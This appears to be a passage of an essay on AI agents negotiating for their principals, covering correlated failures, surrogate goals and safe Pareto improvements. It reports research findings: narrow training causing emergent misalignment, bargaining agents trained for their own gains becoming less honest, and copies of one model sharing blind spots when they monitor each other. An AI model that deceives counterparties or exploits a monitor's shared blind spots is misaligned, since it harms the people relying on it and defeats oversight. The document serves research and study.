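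A person who approves each step is a safeguard only if he is willing to disagree with the machine. In research that Kahn and colleagues review, people relied too much on automation more often when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reliable agent's rare mistakes may therefore be the hardest to catch. Training may help, since 236 West Point cadets were better than similar members of the public at judging when to trust an algorithm's advice. People can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

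The calculations of joint and accumulated risk assumed that failures are independent, which may be wrong when many agents run on the same model. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and found that developers' training choices shaped how their models behaved. One could reasonably infer that agents from one developer would also tend to make the same mistakes, but the study did not test this.

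Shared mistakes make failures happen together, but don't change the average number of failures. The table compares 100 agents that each have a 1 per cent chance of failing.

| | Independent agents | Copies that all fail together |
|---|---|---|
| **Average number of failures** | 1 | 1 |
| **Chance of at least one failure** | 63% | 1% |
| **Chance of more than five failures** | 0.05% | 1% |

The copies are safer if a single failure would ruin everyone. But they are nearly 20 times as likely to ruin a company that could survive losing five suppliers though not a hundred.

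Copies of a model also make poor monitors of each other. An independent monitor that catches nine errors in ten would cut a 1 per cent failure rate to 0.1 per cent. But a monitor that runs on the same model may share the blind spot that caused the error, which would leave the rate at 1 per cent.

Copies can be a danger to each other in a game of chicken, too. In the earlier version, independent drivers crashed in 4 per cent of games. Copies that used the same random numbers would both go straight, and crash, in 20 per cent of games. However, copies should agree about what is fair, which would avoid the clash over computer time.

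### What an erratic agent costs its principal

An erratic agent is hard to test. If an agent always does the same thing in a given situation, testers need to try that situation only once. To be 95 per cent sure that an erratic agent does something ruinous less than 1 per cent of the time, they need about 300 trials without a failure in each situation that matters. When the agent does something strange, they also have to work out whether it is a fault or the behaviour the principal wanted.

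Unpredictability may also spread to work where the principal wants a steady agent. Researchers have found that training a model on a narrow task can cause misbehaviour far outside it, an effect they call emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident in models they had trained to write insecure code. One explanation is that such training changes the model's whole persona.

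*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the effect appears across model families, sizes and training methods. But its cause remains disputed, and the measured rate can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that the effect also varied from question to question, though a model's internal activity before the narrow training gave some indication of how it would score afterwards.

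Studies of risk-taking are closer to a madman agent. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) found that instructions did little to change a model's attitude to risk. Further training changed it reliably, and the change held in tests unlike the training data with one training method. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compared six models' choices in flying a drone, assessing patients and investing money, and found that some had a consistent attitude to risk. If a principal trains its negotiator to be reckless, the negotiator might therefore be reckless in other work too.

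Some evidence suggests that the damage would be limited. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) found that training a model's risk preferences didn't significantly change its scores on a test covering 57 academic subjects. But such a test doesn't measure how the model would behave with its principal's money.

Training AI agents to bargain hard can also have side effects. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), agents trained to maximize their own gains bargained better but became less honest. When the buyer and seller trained together, they gained less in total.

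None of these experiments trained an agent to be erratic in negotiations and then gave it other work, so the claim that the trait would spread is an inference. The uneven results on emergent misalignment suggest that a principal would struggle to predict where it would spread. It would be safer to put any random behaviour in a separate program that the principal can inspect and switch off.

### A lottery instead of an erratic character

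A principal that wants a 12 per cent chance of carrying out a threat can give a steady agent a lottery. Cryptography allows A and B to hold one that neither can rig:

1. Each secretly picks a number from 0 to 99 and publishes a scrambled version of it, which fixes the number without revealing it.
2. If B defies the threat, both reveal their numbers, and anyone can check them against the scrambled versions.
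3. They add the numbers and keep the last two digits. A carries out the threat if the result is below 12.

As long as one side picks at random, all 100 results are equally likely whatever the other side picks. B knows the true odds, so it won't defy a 12 per cent risk because it thinks the risk is only 2 per cent. Testers can examine the rest of the agent as they would any other, and the principal can change the odds by changing one number.

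The lottery needs a rule for when someone refuses to reveal a number. A would rather not carry out its threat, so it could stay silent to avoid doing so, unless silence also triggers the threat. But then a broken connection could trigger it too.

The draw shows only what A is supposed to do. B still needs proof that A will do it, which is as hard to provide as proof that a threat is automated. Proof is easier to provide if a neutral party holds money that the loser will forfeit. But money can be divided, so a guaranteed loss of 12 could replace a 12 per cent chance of losing 100. Lotteries are therefore most useful for penalties that can't be divided, such as ending a contract. They also don't reduce the risk, which combines and accumulates as before.

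### Firm conditions and clear promises

A principal can also leave nothing to chance and have its agent announce exactly what it will punish, how, and what it won't punish. For example, a buyer's agent might end a contract after three missed deliveries and never for any other reason. A record of consistently following these rules gives others reason to believe both the agent's threat to punish violations and its promise not to punish anything else, so the agent avoids the madman's assurance problem.

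Both sides must be able to tell whether the other has kept its word. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check by watching what happens. In one type, called disarmament, a player promises not to use certain options.

If agents can read each other's instructions, each can make its promises depend on what the other's instructions say. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. Normally both defect. But if each player gives its agent the instruction "cooperate if the other agent has this same instruction, and otherwise defect", both agents cooperate, and a player who changed its own agent's instruction would get at most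 2.

This works because both players prefer cooperation to what would otherwise happen. It doesn't settle a game of chicken or a dispute over a prize, where the two sides want different outcomes. Firm conditions also don't make a threat of disaster more believable.

A promise may also stop being reliable if one side grows stronger. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that rapid growth in AI systems' abilities would make it hard for them and humanity to trust each other to keep a bargain. Similarly, if a company is about to upgrade its agent, another company whose agent deals with it may doubt that the new version will honour the old one's promises.

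### Making a clash less harmful

Oesterheld and Conitzer looked for ways to make a failed negotiation less harmful without changing how the two sides bargain. A Pareto improvement makes someone better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off, however the negotiation would have gone.

In one example, two countries want the same desert. Each sends a representative with an army, and each representative can demand the desert or hold back. If both demand it, the countries go to war. The governments could instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home but to treat clashing demands as if they were a war.

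| What the representatives do | Real payoffs with armies | Payoffs they must assume without armies | Real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both demand the desert** | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| **Only the first demands it** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only the second demands it** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Neither demands it** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. But if both demand the desert, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. If each representative demands it one time in four, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, they clash one time in 16, and each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The governments don't need to know how often a clash would happen, because the change does no harm if they never clash.

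The representatives must actually treat a harmless clash as seriously as a war, or both will demand the desert every time. Each government's instruction must also apply only if the other government gives the same one. Otherwise, a country that kept its army would get a payoff of 5 and leave its unarmed neighbour with −5.

A surrogate goal uses the same idea to redirect threats against a single agent. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless it leaves the local market. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to work. If the agent refuses her demand and she burns the money,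 Bob's business is unharmed.

If the two threats work equally well, though, Alice has no reason to choose the harmless one. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore describes a surrogate goal that the agent cares about slightly more than the original goal. A surrogate goal still wouldn't help against someone who wanted to hurt Bob for its own sake.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested the idea on language models with 101 scenarios, each of which had an ordinary threat and a matching threat to burn money. Simply telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. They got much better results by splitting the task into three separate prompts:

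1. The model decides whether the text contains a threat to burn money.
2. If it does, the model rewrites it as the matching ordinary threat.
3. The model responds to the rewritten threat, with no mention of surrogate goals in the prompt.

Further training worked about as well as the three prompts at making models respond alike to the two kinds of threat, but it had more side effects. When money was at risk of burning and nobody had made a threat, the training changed the models' choices by about 9 percentage points, compared with 1 to 5 for the prompts.

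The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old. The scenarios also allowed only two responses, giving in or refusing. If Bob's agent could answer the attack with its own advertisements, it would be unclear which response to burning money would match that.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, replace a disaster with payments. In their version of chicken, a crash is worth −9 to each driver, and in every other outcome the drivers' payoffs add up to 6. Instead of driving at each other, each driver writes down "dare" or "swerve". Both then swerve and pay out enough money to leave each with the payoff that the written choices would have brought. If both wrote "dare", each loses 9 as if they had crashed, and 24 units are left over (the difference between 6 and −18).

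An outsider buys the right to those 24 units beforehand. If he expects both drivers to write "dare" one time in 36, he should pay up to 24/36, or two-thirds of a unit, which the drivers share. They have the same incentives as before, but nobody crashes. The method works only if both sides can enforce the payments and money can replace what would be lost, which excludes most of what is at stake in a war.

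Another type of safe Pareto improvement leaves each side's demands unchanged and changes only what happens when those demands clash. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) calls this renegotiation. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, one AI demands half the control over a future system. Another demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get its way. Under renegotiation, both AIs make the same demands, but if they can't agree, they fight for control without the device.

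All these methods could encourage agents to demand more, much as insurance can encourage people to take risks. DiGiovanni describes an AI that is confident its opponent will back down from a dangerous conflict. The AI refuses to make the conflict safer because the opponent might then stand firm. To reassure the AI, the opponent would have to prove that its demands would have been the same without the safer arrangement, which is hard to verify.

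The two sides may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that, in randomly generated games, payments made safe Pareto improvements more common but tended to make it harder to agree on one.

The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that developers could rule out these methods by accident, for example with a strict rule that an AI must not change its values without human approval. Under that rule, an AI that couldn't reach anyone couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. But an exception could also be dangerous, because an AI might use it to justify other changes. It would be safer for people to decide on any surrogate goal before they deploy the agent.

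### The case for some unpredictability

Others can exploit an agent that always gives way when that is the better choice. Suppose again that two agents are dividing $10 and one of them always demands $7. The other can announce that it will accept slightly less than 5/7 of such demands (about 71 per cent), chosen by lottery. The stubborn agent then averages slightly less than the $5 it would get from an even split.

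The policy lowers a stubborn opponent's average from 3 to about 2.1. If most agents adopted it, principals would have no reason to send stubborn agents, and stubbornness would not spread to 40 per cent of agents as it did in the earlier example. Always refusing would also discourage stubborn agents, but an agent that did so would get nothing from those that remained.

Random responses also help against opponents who go right up to a fixed limit. If a buyer's agent ends a contract only when a delivery is more than five days late, the supplier can safely be five days late every time. If the chance of ending the contract instead rises by 2 percentage points with each day of delay, and the contract is worth $1,000 to the supplier, each extra day costs the supplier $20 on average.

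In both cases the principal can publish the odds, and the agent doesn't need to seem irrational.

This works because the agent loses little by refusing. If refusing the demand for 7 led to a disaster worth −100, the same policy would give the agent an average of 0.71 × 3 − 0.29 × 100, or about −27. The agent would do better to accept every time and get 3, and an opponent that knew this would keep demanding 7.
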